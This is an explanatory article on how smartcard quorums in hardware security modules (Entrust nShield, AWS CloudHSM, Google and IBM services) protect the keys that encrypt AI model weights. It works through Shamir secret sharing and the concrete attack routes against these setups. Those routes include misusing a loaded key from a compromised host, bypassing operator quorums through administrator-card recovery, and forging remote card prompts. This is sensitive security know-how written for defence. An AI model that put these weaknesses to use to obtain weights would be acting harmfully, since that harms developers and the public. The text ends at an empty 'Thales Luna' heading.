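# Smartcard quorums in hardware security modules and the keys that protect AI model weights

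## Hardware security modules, card quorums and encrypted weights

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them on request. Organisations buy HSMs to keep important keys off ordinary computers, where anyone who breaks in could copy them. Some HSMs require several people to present smartcards, for instance any three of five cardholders, before loading a particular key. This requirement is called a quorum and is written k of n. Quorums are useful to AI developers because they can store a trained model in encrypted form, and the secrecy of a multi-terabyte file then depends on a 32-byte key.

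### What the key protects

A model's weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine how it behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, assumes that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage, and cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights avoids almost all of that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and the network's architecture, or layout, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

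The developer's limits and monitoring on its own service do not apply to the copy, and nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports on models from Meta and Mistral.

Model weights are a definite thing to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer can gather the weights on a few secured servers and encrypt them.

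Encryption at rest means that the stored copy is ciphertext, so a stolen disk or backup is useless without the key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights both at rest and in transit. The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with other US agencies and agencies from four allied countries. It goes further, advising organisations that run AI systems built by others to keep the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". For archived releases, it also recommends storing the keys separately from the encrypted model, so that nobody can reach both in one place.

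Keeping the key separate from the encrypted weights matters because the key is the only secret. Ciphers such as AES, the usual choice for bulk data, are public, so anyone with the key and the ciphertext can recover the weights with free software on any machine. Every backup adds another copy of the ciphertext, so a prudent developer assumes that an attacker will get one. The ciphertext is as large as the model, but a 256-bit key is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough to photograph from a screen.

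### Modules, hosts and two layers of keys

A module's host is the general-purpose computer that sends it commands, and host memory is that computer's RAM. Without a module, the key has to be kept on the host. *Mission Impossible* (Salin and Fokin, 2021) describes the common pattern, in which a configuration file points to a stored key and the service reads the key into host memory when it needs to encrypt something. An intruder who controls the host can then read the key too. Deleting the key after use helps only in part, because the operating system may already have written that memory to disk in a swap file or a crash dump.

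Encrypting a stored key creates a second key that must also be protected. A hardware security module ends this regress by holding the last key and performing cryptographic operations with it inside the device. The glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists both functions, safeguarding keys and providing cryptographic processing. The host sends data and a credential, and the module returns only the result. If the device only stored the key, the key would have to leave it for every use. An administrator can mark the key as non-exportable, which means the module will never output it in plaintext.

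Salin and Fokin argue that a hardware security module is itself only as safe as the password or key that grants access to it, so using one merely moves the problem. They seem right about use of the protected key but too pessimistic about copying it. An attacker with a stolen password can use the key through the module, but this does not give the attacker a copy of it.

Modules have limited storage, and many keys have to survive a hardware failure, so the host often stores them in encrypted form. Entrust's *Security Worlds*, the documentation for its nShield modules, describes such a design. According to Entrust, an attacker who copies the encrypted key files (key blobs) from the host gains nothing without the secrets held in the module and on the administrators' cards. Entrust also writes that keys are available in plain text only on secure hardware. That is a vendor's description of its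 own product, and it covers the keys that the module manages, not everything that an application may encrypt with them.

The gap comes from the way in which people encrypt large files. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* sets out the standard procedure for its key management service:

1. The host generates a fresh symmetric key, the data key, and encrypts the file with it.
2. The host sends the data key to the service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under a long-term key that never leaves the service.
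3. The host stores the wrapped data key near the encrypted file.
4. To read the file, the host sends the wrapped data key back, the service unwraps it and returns it in plaintext, and the host decrypts the file.

One reason for the two layers is convenience, since a few long-term keys can cover any number of files. Another is the volume of data. Google Cloud accepts at most 64 KiB per encryption or decryption request, so a terabyte sent directly would take about fifteen million requests.

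The key service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, works the same way. AWS states that the service cannot encrypt data with a data key, so the customer does that elsewhere, for example with OpenSSL. For decryption, AWS returns the data key in plaintext and tells the customer to erase it from memory after use. The claim that the key never leaves the module therefore holds only for the long-term key in this design. Whenever someone decrypts the weights, the data key is in host memory for at least as long as the work takes.

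### Splitting a secret over several cards

The device's software can enforce a quorum, as in products that count signed approvals. A quorum can also rest on arithmetic, so that fewer than the required k people could not produce the secret even if they rewrote the software. This arithmetic comes from *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when six or more of them are present. With padlocks, the smallest solution takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme gives each scientist a point on a curve instead.

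Suppose that any two of three people should be able to recover the secret number 11. Two points determine a straight line and one point does not, so a dealer picks a line that passes through 11 at x = 0 and has a random slope, here 7. All arithmetic is modulo 17: divide by 17 and keep the remainder. The line is

q(x) = 11 + 7x (mod 17)

and each person receives its value at one point:

- q(1) = 18, which leaves 1
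- q(2) = 25, which leaves 8
- q(3) = 32, which leaves 15

These values, 1, 8 and 15, are the shares. The first two people recover the secret by extending the line back to x = 0. The line rises by 8 − 1 = 7 between x = 1 and x = 2, so its value at x = 0 is 1 − 7 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17.

The first person learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her share fits a secret of 11 with slope 7, a secret of 5 with slope 13, and a secret of 0 with slope 1. For each of the 17 possible secrets, exactly one slope passes through her point. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and more computing power would not help her narrow them down.

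For a quorum of k, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret. The prime must be larger than both the secret and the number of shares. A real 256-bit key therefore needs a much larger prime than 17, unless the dealer cuts the key into blocks and shares each block separately.

Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1, for example three of five. The owners can then lose two shares and still recover the key, while a thief who obtains two cannot. Entrust similarly advises card users to keep n below twice k, so that anyone who holds a full quorum of cards can be sure that no second quorum exists elsewhere. A shareholder's refusal to cooperate has the same effect as a lost share. In a three-of-five scheme, the key remains available if two people refuse, but not if three do.

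The dealer can also renew the shares without changing the secret. If the dealer draws a new line through 11, say with slope 3, the shares become 14, 0 and 3. A thief who stole the first holder's old share, 1, and later the second holder's new share, 0, would compute the wrong secret, 2. Renewal therefore stops a thief who steals shares one at a time over the years from combining shares of different issues. Any k shares of the same issue still reveal the secret, however old they are.

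The scheme does not protect against a participant who presents a false share. If the second person presents 9 instead of 8, the calculation yields 10, and there is no way to tell from the result who cheated. Salin and Fokin describe extensions, known as verifiable secret sharing, that let participants check their shares.

None of this protects the secret while it is being recovered. Whoever does the subtraction above learns the number 11, and the dealer knew it from the start. Shamir's own example has the same weakness. He imagined a company whose executives each carry a magnetic card with one share of the key that signs the company's cheques. A signing device reads any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs and destroys the copy. The device holds the whole key while it signs, so a person who had tampered with it beforehand could keep a copy. Shamir's remark that the device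 holds no secret, and so needs no protection against inspection, is true only between signatures.

How well the cards protect the secret against a computer intruder depends on where the shares are combined. If a program on the host combines them, the whole secret appears in host memory, and an intruder there can take it as soon as the honest cardholders finish their ceremony. If the module combines them, the intruder has to attack the module or intercept unprotected shares on their way to it. With nShield's operator cards, the module combines the shares.

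### Who attacks, and what can leak

Four attackers cover most of what follows.

- An intruder with full control of the host can read its memory and files, replace its programs, and send the module any command that the legitimate software could send. He has no cards, but he can wait until the holders present theirs.
- One dishonest card holder has a genuine share and a legitimate reason to be in the room. In a three-of-five scheme this person still needs two accomplices, or two colleagues who do not notice what they are authorising.
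- A thief of cards may hold several shares, possibly a full quorum. Entrust's operator cards work only with a module from the same installation, and each card can have its own passphrase. The passphrase is optional, and some applications do not support it.
- Someone with physical access to the module can try to open it, probe its circuits, or measure its power consumption and emissions while it works.

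A real opponent may combine several roles. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI laboratories against the most capable states, plans for operations comparable to a thousand experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its list of attack routes includes insiders, physical intrusion, network exploitation and side channels, so one adversary might own the host, recruit a card holder and bribe a technician.

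To defend against any of them, a developer that keeps its weights encrypted behind a card quorum needs to know whether the key ever reaches host memory and what is still protected once a machine has decrypted the weights. Neither question has a single answer, because three different secrets can leak, with different consequences.

The long-term key is the most damaging one to have stolen. An attacker with a copy can unwrap every data key ever wrapped under it and decrypt every matching model file he can obtain, including old backups, without using the module or the cards again. Switching to a new long-term key does not protect files he has already copied. An intruder on the host may not need a copy, because while the key is loaded and he has the credentials to use it, he can submit wrapped data keys to the module and get them back unwrapped. Unlike a stolen copy, this method stops working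 when he loses access to the host or the module unloads the key.

Google Cloud advises generating a new data key every time data is written, so a developer who does this loses only one version of one model with each stolen key. But stealing a key gets around a defence that many people in the field rely on, which is the size of the weights. RAND points out that this size makes theft easier to detect or prevent, and Thiergart and colleagues want hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the machines holding the weights. A data key is only 32 bytes, so no practical cap would stop it. The cap still helps if all the encrypted weights are behind it too, but under the draft standard some may not be. Large transfers between sites must travel on encrypted physical media, and someone who steals one of those drives needs only the key to read the weights.

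The remaining case is an attacker who reaches the plaintext weights. He has nothing to decrypt, so neither the cards nor the module's keys can stop him, even if the module has kept its long-term key secret. Limits on outbound traffic still work against him because he has to move terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues accept that sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation, and they want decryption to take place inside the AI accelerator, the chip that runs the model, with keys that the host cannot read. RAND had suggested hardware that, like an HSM, holds the weights and offers only an interface for running the model. According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial accelerators still did not meet the draft standard's requirements as of March 2026.

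## How nShield modules rebuild a key from operator cards

Entrust publishes enough about its nShield modules for an outsider to follow a key from the cards into the device. *Security World Keys* (2026) lists the keys in an installation and explains what protects each one. *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module* (2024) is one model's security policy, the public document that accompanies its certification under FIPS 140-3, the US standard under which laboratories test cryptographic modules. Entrust wrote both, but the policy deserves somewhat more trust because it describes specific hardware and firmware versions submitted for testing, at Level 3 of the standard's four levels.

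This example uses a set of five operator cards with a quorum of three. The cards protect one application key, which the developer uses to wrap the data keys for its encrypted weights.

### Creating the cards and the key

Entrust calls an installation a Security World. It consists of one or more modules that all hold the same 256-bit AES module key, a set of administrator cards, and a directory of encrypted files on the host. Operator cards are optional.

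An operator card set can contain 1 to 64 cards, according to Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)*. The administrator has to specify any quorum larger than one, because the command-line tool described in Entrust's *Managing card sets and softcards* creates a one-of-one set by default. The application also has to support the larger quorum, and some programs can't prompt for a second card. PKCS #11, a standard interface through which many programs use a module, has the same limitation. Entrust's *nShield-specific PKCS#11 API extensions* describes separate login calls for larger quorums. A developer who wants three people to take part needs software that makes these calls, or has to load the cards beforehand with an Entrust utility.

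Entrust's *Logical Tokens* and the security policy describe how the module creates a three-of-five set:

1. The module generates a logical token, which is a random 256-bit AES key.
2. It encrypts the logical token, along with some metadata, under the module key.
3. It splits this ciphertext into five shares with Shamir's scheme, so that any three of them rebuild it.
4. For each share, it derives a separate share key from the module key, the passphrase of that card (if it has one) and some further information.
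5. It encrypts each share under its share key, adds an authentication code, and writes the result to a card.

Unlike in Shamir's own example, three shares here yield only a ciphertext, which is useless without the module key. Encrypting the shares again, under keys that also come from the module key, makes each card's passphrase necessary for reading that card and lets the module detect a false share, which Shamir's scheme cannot do. The authentication code is 256 bits long, and nobody can compute it without the share key, so the module can reject an altered share before it spoils the calculation.

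The module next generates the application key internally and attaches a list of permissions, for example to decrypt but not to export. One permission, which works only once, lets the module output the key encrypted under the logical token. The host stores this output, called the key blob. The permission identifies the logical token by its hash and sets a minimum quorum and a maximum number of cards. Once the module has written the blob, ordinary users of the key cannot make the module write another blob under a weaker card set.

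The blob contains both the key and its permissions, and an authentication code covers both. If an intruder edits the file to add an export permission, the module will not load the blob.

A key is more vulnerable when it is created, because software on the host specifies its permissions and sends them to the module with the request for the new key. An intruder who controls the host at that point could request a key that permits export. The module can return a signed certificate with the hash of the new key and its permissions, so a developer can check on a separate machine what the module created.

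### Loading the key

When the developer needs the weights, three cardholders present their cards, either together at the module or remotely by a method described below. The following steps apply to a local card reader.

1. The host sends the command LoadLogicalToken, which starts the reassembly.
2. A cardholder inserts a card and, if it has a passphrase, types this at the host. The host sends the command ReadShare. The module reads the encrypted share from the card, derives the share key, checks the authentication code and decrypts the share.
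3. Two more cardholders do the same, each with another ReadShare command.
4. With three shares in its memory, the module rebuilds the ciphertext and decrypts it under the module key. It now holds the logical token in RAM.
5. The host sends the key blob with the command LoadBlob. The module derives decryption keys from the logical token, checks and decrypts the blob, and keeps the application key in RAM.
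6. The module returns a handle, which is an identifier that the host uses to refer to the loaded key. The handle contains nothing of the key itself.
7. The host sends a wrapped data key together with the handle and the command Decrypt, and the module returns the data key.

If somebody resets the module after the second card, the cardholders have to restart the reassembly. A reset also erases any logical tokens and application keys from the module's RAM, but the module key survives.

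On the nShield 5s, the card reader plugs into a serial port on the module, so a share from a local card does not pass through the host. Commands from the host travel over the computer's internal PCIe bus in an encrypted session. The encryption protects them from someone who taps the bus, but not from an intruder on the host, where the session begins and ends.

### Where each secret goes

The table below traces the secrets through creation and loading for a key that the module generated and whose permissions forbid export. "Cable" means the line from a local card reader to the module.

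| Secret | Card | Cable | Host memory | Module RAM | Module flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Encrypted | Encrypted | Absent with a local reader; encrypted in transit with a remote card | Decrypted during reassembly | Absent |
| Logical token | Only as shares of its ciphertext | Only as shares of its ciphertext | Absent | Plaintext while loaded | Absent |
| Module key | Absent from operator cards | Absent | Only encrypted, from the installation's files | Plaintext while in use | Present |
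| Application key | Absent | Absent | Only encrypted, inside the key blob | Plaintext while loaded | Absent |
| Passphrase | Absent; affects the share key | Absent | Plaintext, then a hash | Hash, during share decryption | Absent |
| Key blob | Absent by default | Absent | Present | Present during loading | Absent by default |

Entrust's documents differ on whether the module key is encrypted in flash. The security policy lists it as plaintext, but *Security World Keys* states that the module encrypts this storage under a key unique to the device and its firmware. An intruder on the host cannot read the flash in either case. The difference could matter if someone opens the module, because the resin around the circuit board would be the main obstacle to reading a plaintext key.

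The passphrase is the only secret in the table that an intruder on the host can read directly. According to Entrust, the system hashes the passphrase with SHA-1 and combines the result with the module key to produce the key that encrypts data on the card. The hash reaches the module as a parameter of the ReadShare command, and it appears in the host's debug output if debugging is on. Passphrases therefore protect against someone who steals the cards, but do little against an intruder who is already on the host when cardholders enter them.

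An administrator can also store key blobs inside the module instead of on the host. Entrust's *Working with keys* recommends this only for users whose regulators demand it. According to Entrust, it adds no security and exposes the administrator cards to more risk. The advice makes sense because the blob is already encrypted, so an attacker who steals it from the host still cannot read the key.

### Why three stolen cards are not enough

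If a thief steals three operator cards that have no passphrases and puts them into his own nShield module, they fail a challenge-response check. The module and the card must each prove that it holds a key derived from the original installation's module key, and the thief's module has a different module key.

He might avoid the check by extracting the data from the card chips in a laboratory. He would then have three encrypted shares, but the three share keys that decrypt them all depend on the 256-bit module key. Even if somebody gave him the decrypted shares, combining them would produce only the encrypted logical token, which also takes the module key to decrypt. The decrypted token would let him open the key blob, but the blob is stored on the host, not on the cards.

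The module key also prevents a thief from testing passphrases on his own computers. To check a guess he has to derive the share key, which requires a module from the right installation. Each failed attempt adds four seconds to a penalty time, and the module makes him wait whenever the total exceeds 14 seconds. If the penalty counts down in real time, he can make about one guess every four seconds and try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about eleven hours. A short PIN therefore gives little protection against a thief who also has access to the module.

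A thief who steals the right module along with the cards has a much better chance of loading the key. The module keeps its module key when the power is off, because the installation has to work after a restart. If the thief takes a whole server with its module, files and login credentials, three cards without passphrases are enough to load the key. Storing the operator cards in the same room as the server would lose most of their benefit.

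### When the application key stays out of host memory

If Entrust's description of the firmware is accurate, an application key never appears in plaintext in host memory when three conditions hold. The module must have generated the key. The key's permissions must not allow anyone to export it, either directly or by wrapping it under another key that an attacker knows. And nobody may use the administrator cards to override those permissions. This protection doesn't require a card quorum, so the plaintext of a key that the module loads without any card also stays out of host memory, but anyone who controls the host can use that key at any time.

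The Import command loads a plaintext key that already exists outside the module. Entrust's *Working with keys* recommends generating a new key wherever possible, because an existing key has been on a hard disk in a known format and may survive on backup media. A developer that encrypted its weights before buying modules should assume this applies to its keys. Importing them protects against future intruders on the host, but not against the use of copies somebody already has. It is safer to generate a new application key in the module, re-encrypt the weights under fresh data keys, and destroy the old ciphertext where possible.

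The Export command returns a key in plaintext if the key's permissions allow it. Entrust's *nCore API commands* advises that most private keys should forbid export, and Entrust's standard tools leave this permission out of those for a secret key's ordinary use. Software that sets its own permissions can include it. Wrapping, which encrypts one key under another, can also expose a key, because a wrapped key is safe only if the wrapping key is. Entrust describes conversion between key formats as a potential weak point. Formal analysis is needed to determine whether a sequence of permitted commands can reveal a key.

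A softcard is a file on the host that imitates a single smartcard. It contains the only share of a one-of-one logical token, which the module encrypted using the module key and a passphrase. Someone who copies the file elsewhere cannot use it without a module from the same installation. When the softcard loads the application key, the key stays inside the module and does not enter host memory. However, softcards remove the need for a physical card and a second person. An intruder on the host already has the file, so he can capture the passphrase when someone types it and then load the key whenever he likes.

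The data key still comes back to the host in plaintext. The ban on exporting keys does not apply to it, because the module cannot distinguish a data key from any other 32 bytes that the host once encrypted. Alternatively, the DeriveKey command can unwrap a data key into the module's own memory and return only a handle. The data key then never reaches the host either, but the weights have to pass through the module over a bulk channel, whose speed limits how practical this is.

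### What approved mode forbids

The security policy applies to what FIPS calls the approved mode of operation, which an administrator selects by choosing the FIPS 140 Level 3 setting when creating the installation. Entrust's default is Level 2, so a developer who buys a module with a Level 3 certificate does not automatically run it in the mode the certificate describes.

In approved mode, only public keys can enter or leave the module in plaintext. Secret keys must be encrypted, and a request to import or export them in any other form fails with an error code. This rule applies regardless of the key's permissions, so an intruder who controlled the host when the key was created and requested an exportable key still cannot export it in plaintext. The administrator cards cannot authorize plaintext export of secret keys either. To switch the installation out of this mode, an administrator must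 first erase the module's unprotected secrets, including the module key.

Approved mode also requires someone to present a card before the module will generate an application key or create a new card set. Any single administrator or operator card from the installation is enough. This rule keeps an intruder on the host from creating keys alone, but it is not a quorum, and a card left unattended in a reader would satisfy it.

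Entrust presents the Level 3 setting as an option for customers with a regulatory requirement, but it seems more valuable than that for a key that protects model weights. Its ban on plaintext export is the simplest protection in the design, and it does not depend on a developer having written every permission correctly. The setting is less flexible, since the developer cannot import existing secret keys in plaintext, and the certification did not include tests of some attacks, such as measuring the module's power consumption.

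### What the quorum authorises

The three cardholders authorise the module to load a key, but they do not see or approve what the host then asks it to decrypt. The security policy identifies an ordinary user by a login key that the client application holds on the host, and it lists LoadBlob and Decrypt among the services open to that user. The operator cards are needed only because the module cannot open the blob without the logical token.

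According to Entrust, a loaded key is available only to the application that loaded it. This keeps honest users of a shared module from using each other's keys, but it does not stop an intruder who controls the host from submitting requests as the application. The module also has a command that produces a ticket for a loaded key, which another program can exchange for its own handle to that key.

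An intruder would need only a short window. The policy assumes that the module can process about 2^20 commands a minute, or roughly a million, when it estimates how hard it would be to guess a login. Decryption may well be slower, but a developer has perhaps hundreds or thousands of wrapped data keys, so even at one per cent of that rate an intruder could unwrap them all within a minute. Misuse of a legitimately loaded key is therefore a more realistic danger than theft of the key itself, and the available defences all limit how long or how often anyone can use the loaded key.

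#### Persistence

An operator card set is non-persistent by default, which means the module removes the application key from its RAM as soon as somebody takes the last required card out of the reader. Only that card has to stay in place, so in a three-of-five set, two cardholders can take their cards and leave once the key is loaded. The third can end the session at any time by removing her card.

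With a persistent card set, the key stays in the module after the last card is removed from the reader. The module removes the key when the application closes its connection or requests the key's removal, when a time limit expires, when somebody clears the module, or when the power fails. An administrator decides whether a set is persistent when creating it and cannot change this afterwards.

Persistence suits a service that must run unattended, but a quorum's approval in January may still allow decryption in March. A non-persistent set limits how many modules can use the key at once, because each must keep a card in its reader. A three-of-five set can serve at most three modules. Once the third has loaded the key, only two cards remain, which is too few to load it on a fourth.

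Loading model weights does not seem to need a persistent set. The host needs the application key only while it unwraps a data key, and can then decrypt the weights without the module. Three people could meet, unwrap one data key and remove the last card within minutes. They would have to meet again whenever a machine restarted without the weights or the data key in memory, which is presumably why operators are tempted to use persistent sets.

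#### Time-outs and use limits

The administrator can give a card set a time-out in seconds, minutes, hours or days. The module unloads the set, persistent or not, once that much time has passed since loading. A setting of zero means no time-out. Entrust's example card set listing shows a three-of-five set with a 20-minute time-out. After a time-out, another application cannot load the set until somebody removes and reinserts the card, so leaving a card in the reader does not renew the permission.

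Limits can also go into the permissions of the key itself:

- A time limit restricts how long the loaded key remains usable.
- A count limit restricts the number of operations. Since opening one model takes a single unwrapping, a low limit would let the intended load go ahead and stop an intruder from unwrapping the whole archive.
- A counter in the module's non-volatile memory survives restarts. It works only within one module, so a developer with four modules has four separate counts, and Entrust's standard code for building permissions has no ready-made way to add such a counter.
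- The permissions can restrict the key to signed programs that run inside the module. In principle, a developer could write one that checks each request before it decrypts anything.

Even with a limit of one operation, the intruder can replace the wrapped data key that the application meant to send with another one, which the module will then unwrap. The intended load fails, which at least gives the cardholders a reason to investigate. The modules can also keep a signed audit log of key loading and, optionally, of each use of a key. The log does not prevent misuse, but someone who compares it with the number of models loaded would notice extra decryptions.

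### Cards at a distance

Entrust has two systems for presenting cards remotely when a module is somewhere three people cannot conveniently visit. Both prevent the host from accessing the shares.

Remote Operator lets a cardholder send her share to a distant module by inserting her card into an attended module near her. The attended module reads the share, encrypts it with session keys agreed between the two modules, and sends it over the network. Both modules must belong to the same installation, and the card set must be persistent.

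Remote Administration needs only one module and a special type of card. The card and the distant module agree on session keys directly, and the module uses an Entrust public key built into its firmware to check that the card is genuine. A share travels between them only after both steps. The host and the network relay messages that they cannot decrypt, and Entrust claims that the channel resists both eavesdropping and tampering. Remote Administration also works with non-persistent sets.

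An intruder on the host gains no share from either system. But three people at separate desks cannot see which machine they are unlocking, who else is present or whether anyone is in a strange hurry, as they could in a server room. They rely on a message that asks them to insert their cards, and an intruder who can forge that message does not need to break the encryption. A developer that uses remote cards would want the cardholders to confirm each request independently, such as by telephoning a known colleague.

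### Recovery through the administrator cards

If operator cards are broken or lost and too few are left for a quorum, Entrust's modules can restore recoverable keys using the Administrator Card Set. When the module creates a recoverable application key, it also creates a recovery blob, a second encrypted copy of the key. It encrypts this copy under a public key, and the matching private key is encrypted under a logical token split among the administrator cards.

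Entrust's rocs utility replaces the operator card set that protects a key. The administrators select the key and a new card set, then present a quorum of administrator cards followed by a quorum of the new operator cards. The module then writes a new key blob under the new set. The key itself does not change, and the holders of the old operator cards take no part in the process.

The new card set can have a different quorum from the old one, so a quorum of administrators can move a recoverable key from a three-of-five set to a one-of-one set and give the card to one person. If the administrator quorum is two, two people can gain use of a key that was supposed to require three. An attacker can therefore choose whichever quorum is easier to collect, the cardholders' or the administrators'. The tool replaces the old key blob in the host's files, which the original cardholders might notice, but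 administrators could avoid this by working on a copy of the files.

Administrators can export a recoverable key in plaintext only when the module is outside approved mode. In approved mode, the module will still move the key to another card set.

Administrator cards also lack some of the protection that makes stolen operator cards useless. An administrator must be able to load them into a new module that does not yet have the installation's module key, so nShield modules encrypt two of the cards' logical tokens under a fixed, publicly known key, which for AES is all zeros. Entrust acknowledges that this key provides no confidentiality. One of the two tokens protects the installation's module key.

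It seems to follow that a thief who could read the contents of a quorum of administrator cards, and who had a copy of the host's files, could calculate the module key on an ordinary computer. Passphrases on the cards would be the remaining obstacle, and he could test guesses without a module slowing him down. With the module key he could obtain the recovery key and then every recoverable application key. The ban on export in approved mode would not stop him because he would not be using a module. Entrust does not describe the attack in these terms, and the cards may resist attempts to read them. But it does warn that an attacker with the administrator cards and the recovery data could re-create the installation.

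Replacing the administrator cards does not cancel the old ones. According to Entrust, an attacker with the old set and an old copy of the host's files could still re-create all the keys, and one with a current backup could also re-create keys made after the replacement. Entrust recommends erasing the old cards as soon as the new ones exist, and inserting administrator cards only into a module connected to a trusted server.

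A developer can avoid this route by turning recovery off. An administrator can do this for the whole installation only when creating it, or for a single key only when creating that key. Once recovery data exists, nobody can securely remove it. Keys that load without cards remain recoverable even with recovery off, because a quorum of administrators can always recover the module key that protects them.

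Without recovery, losing three cards makes the application key permanently unusable. This may be tolerable for weights if a machine still holds them in plaintext, since the developer can encrypt that copy under a new key. An archived model with no running copy would be lost. Recovery also gives the administrator cards a way to reach the weights, so a developer that keeps it on should set the administrator quorum at least as high as the operator quorum and give the administrator cards to people who do not hold operator cards.

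## Other products: signed approvals, and shares combined elsewhere

Entrust is not the only manufacturer to advertise "M of N" control, but others use the phrase for mechanisms that stop different attackers.

In an approval quorum, members sign a request with their own private keys, and the module's firmware counts the signatures. The members hold no shares of a secret, and the application key stays whole inside the module. In a share quorum, such as nShield's, each member holds a share of a secret. Some products combine the shares on an ordinary computer, and one combines them in the module but only to grant a login.

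### AWS CloudHSM

AWS CloudHSM gives a customer a cluster of dedicated hardware modules in Amazon's data centres. It is a different product from the AWS key service that returns data keys in plaintext.

Each member of a CloudHSM quorum first creates an RSA key pair, which consists of a private key for signing and a public key for checking the signatures. According to AWS's *registerQuorumPubKey*, the member then registers the public key along with a signed token of random data, which proves that she holds the private key. An approval takes four steps:

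1. A user requests a token for the operation he wants to perform.
2. M members sign the token with their private keys.
3. The user submits the signatures, and the module checks each one against the registered public keys.
4. If enough signatures are valid, the module performs the operation.

This design has no shares to combine. The module holds the complete application key before anybody signs, and only the firmware prevents the key from being used until there are enough signatures.

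AWS groups the operations that a quorum can guard into services. Two of these concern the use of keys:

- The key-management service covers wrapping, unwrapping, sharing a key with another user, ending that sharing, and changing a key's attributes.
- The key-usage service covers signing.

The remaining services cover administration, including user accounts and the quorum value. Decryption was not on the list in November 2025, and AWS still had the same two services for key users in May 2026. The choice suits encrypted model weights less well than it suits a certificate authority, which signs rarely and cares about every signature.

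Each key has its own quorum value, which the customer sets when the module generates, imports or unwraps the key. The value cannot exceed the number of users with access to the key, counting its owner. A key that needs three approvals must therefore have at least three users, any of whom may have other rights over it.

#### What the quorum covers when a model is opened

Suppose a developer puts a quorum of three on its long-term key and stores a wrapped data key next to each model. To open a model, the developer's software sends the module a request to unwrap the data key. Once three members sign, the module decrypts the data key and stores it internally as a new key. Any program with access to the data key can then use it to decrypt any amount of data without further signatures, since no quorum applies to decryption.

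They control even less if the software never uses the unwrap operation. Many applications encrypt the data key as ordinary data, then send it back for ordinary decryption. If the long-term key permits decryption, the host gets the data key in plaintext without anyone's approval. The developer might have configured the quorum correctly and still have no quorum on decrypting the data key.

A developer can close this gap by creating a long-term key that may unwrap but may not decrypt. The quorum on changing attributes then becomes important, because without it an intruder might switch decryption on. The quorum on wrapping blocks a different attack, in which an intruder exports one key encrypted under another that he can use.

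The unwrapped data key is still inside the module, but the host needs it in plaintext to decrypt terabytes at a useful speed. One way to export it is to wrap it again under a key that the host knows. If the data key has a quorum value, this takes a second round of signatures. The developer can avoid that round by not setting a quorum on the data key, but an intruder could then export it without signatures too. Either way, the data key ends up in host memory, as it does with nShield.

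#### Who controls the approvers

The members of a CloudHSM quorum are user accounts, so whoever manages the accounts has some power over the quorum. AWS uses one key pair for both quorum approval and multi-factor login. If somebody changes the password of an account that uses both, the account loses its registration as an approver, and its user has to register again.

An administrator who could reset passwords without anyone else's approval might therefore take over three accounts, register his own keys and approve his own request. AWS can also require a quorum for password changes, and a developer who relies on key approvals should turn this on. But someone has to set the minimum number of approvals first, and according to AWS's *Using quorum authentication for crypto officers*, written for an older command-line tool, any officer can do this, even one who has not registered a signing key.

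Members also need to know what they are signing. If an intruder on the host swaps the token for one that belongs to another request, a member who signs without checking gives the intruder a valid approval. nShield cardholders cannot check the host's requests. Signed approvals can show each member the exact request, but only if the token describes it fully and the member's own software displays it.

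Collecting signatures is mostly manual work. In an older answer on re:Post, AWS's question forum, the CloudHSM team wrote that neither PKCS #11 nor the standard Java interface offered a reasonable way to manage quorum operations. Customers had told the team that people, rather than programs, mainly handled keys that need a quorum. The customer who asked wanted his own software to collect the approvals, and the team said it was working on features for that. A developer who wants to build approvals into an automatic model-loading service will probably have to write some code.

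### Google and IBM

Google's Single-tenant Cloud HSM, which reserves part of several modules for one customer, also counts signatures, but only for administrative operations. According to Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, a quorum must approve enabling, disabling, refreshing or deleting the customer's installation (the instance), and replacing the administrators' signing keys. The customer's developers can create keys and decrypt with them without the quorum's approval.

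An administrator proposes an operation, and Google's service takes an unchangeable snapshot of the system's state. The required number of administrators, for example three of five, then sign challenges with keys they created outside Google Cloud. Somebody uploads the signatures and executes the proposal. A proposal expires after 24 hours, so nobody can save an approval and use it months later.

An intruder with ordinary credentials can unwrap data keys on such an instance without any quorum member noticing. The quorum does, however, control whether decryption stays available. Google automatically disables the instance unless a quorum of three administrators refreshes it at least every 120 days, and every operation with its keys fails while it is disabled.

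They can also end it early by disabling the instance, but this takes a quorum too, whereas removing one card is enough with a non-persistent nShield card set. Requiring a quorum protects against a malicious or careless shutdown, but it slows down the response to a break-in. A developer on Google's service would need a faster way to cut off access, such as removing the intruder's permissions.

Google also plans for lost keys. According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*, every member has to sign a challenge when the customer first registers the signing keys, which would reveal any key whose private half is missing. Google Cloud's *Class QuorumParameters (3.11.0)* specifies that the number of required approvals is smaller than the number of registered keys, so the customer can lose at least one key and still reach a quorum. If the customer loses too many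 keys to reach a quorum, Google cannot restore access, and the instance stops working when its 120 days run out.

IBM says its Hyper Protect Crypto Services uses smartcards to store an administrator's signature key and parts of the master key. Administrators use the signature key to approve commands, and the parts are used to load the master key into the module. Someone watching three people use their cards at an IBM terminal therefore could not tell whether they were signing a request, supplying parts of a key, or both. IBM Redbooks also describes a way to initialise the master key from recovery modules instead of smartcards, so customers apparently do not have to split it across cards.

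### Thales Luna

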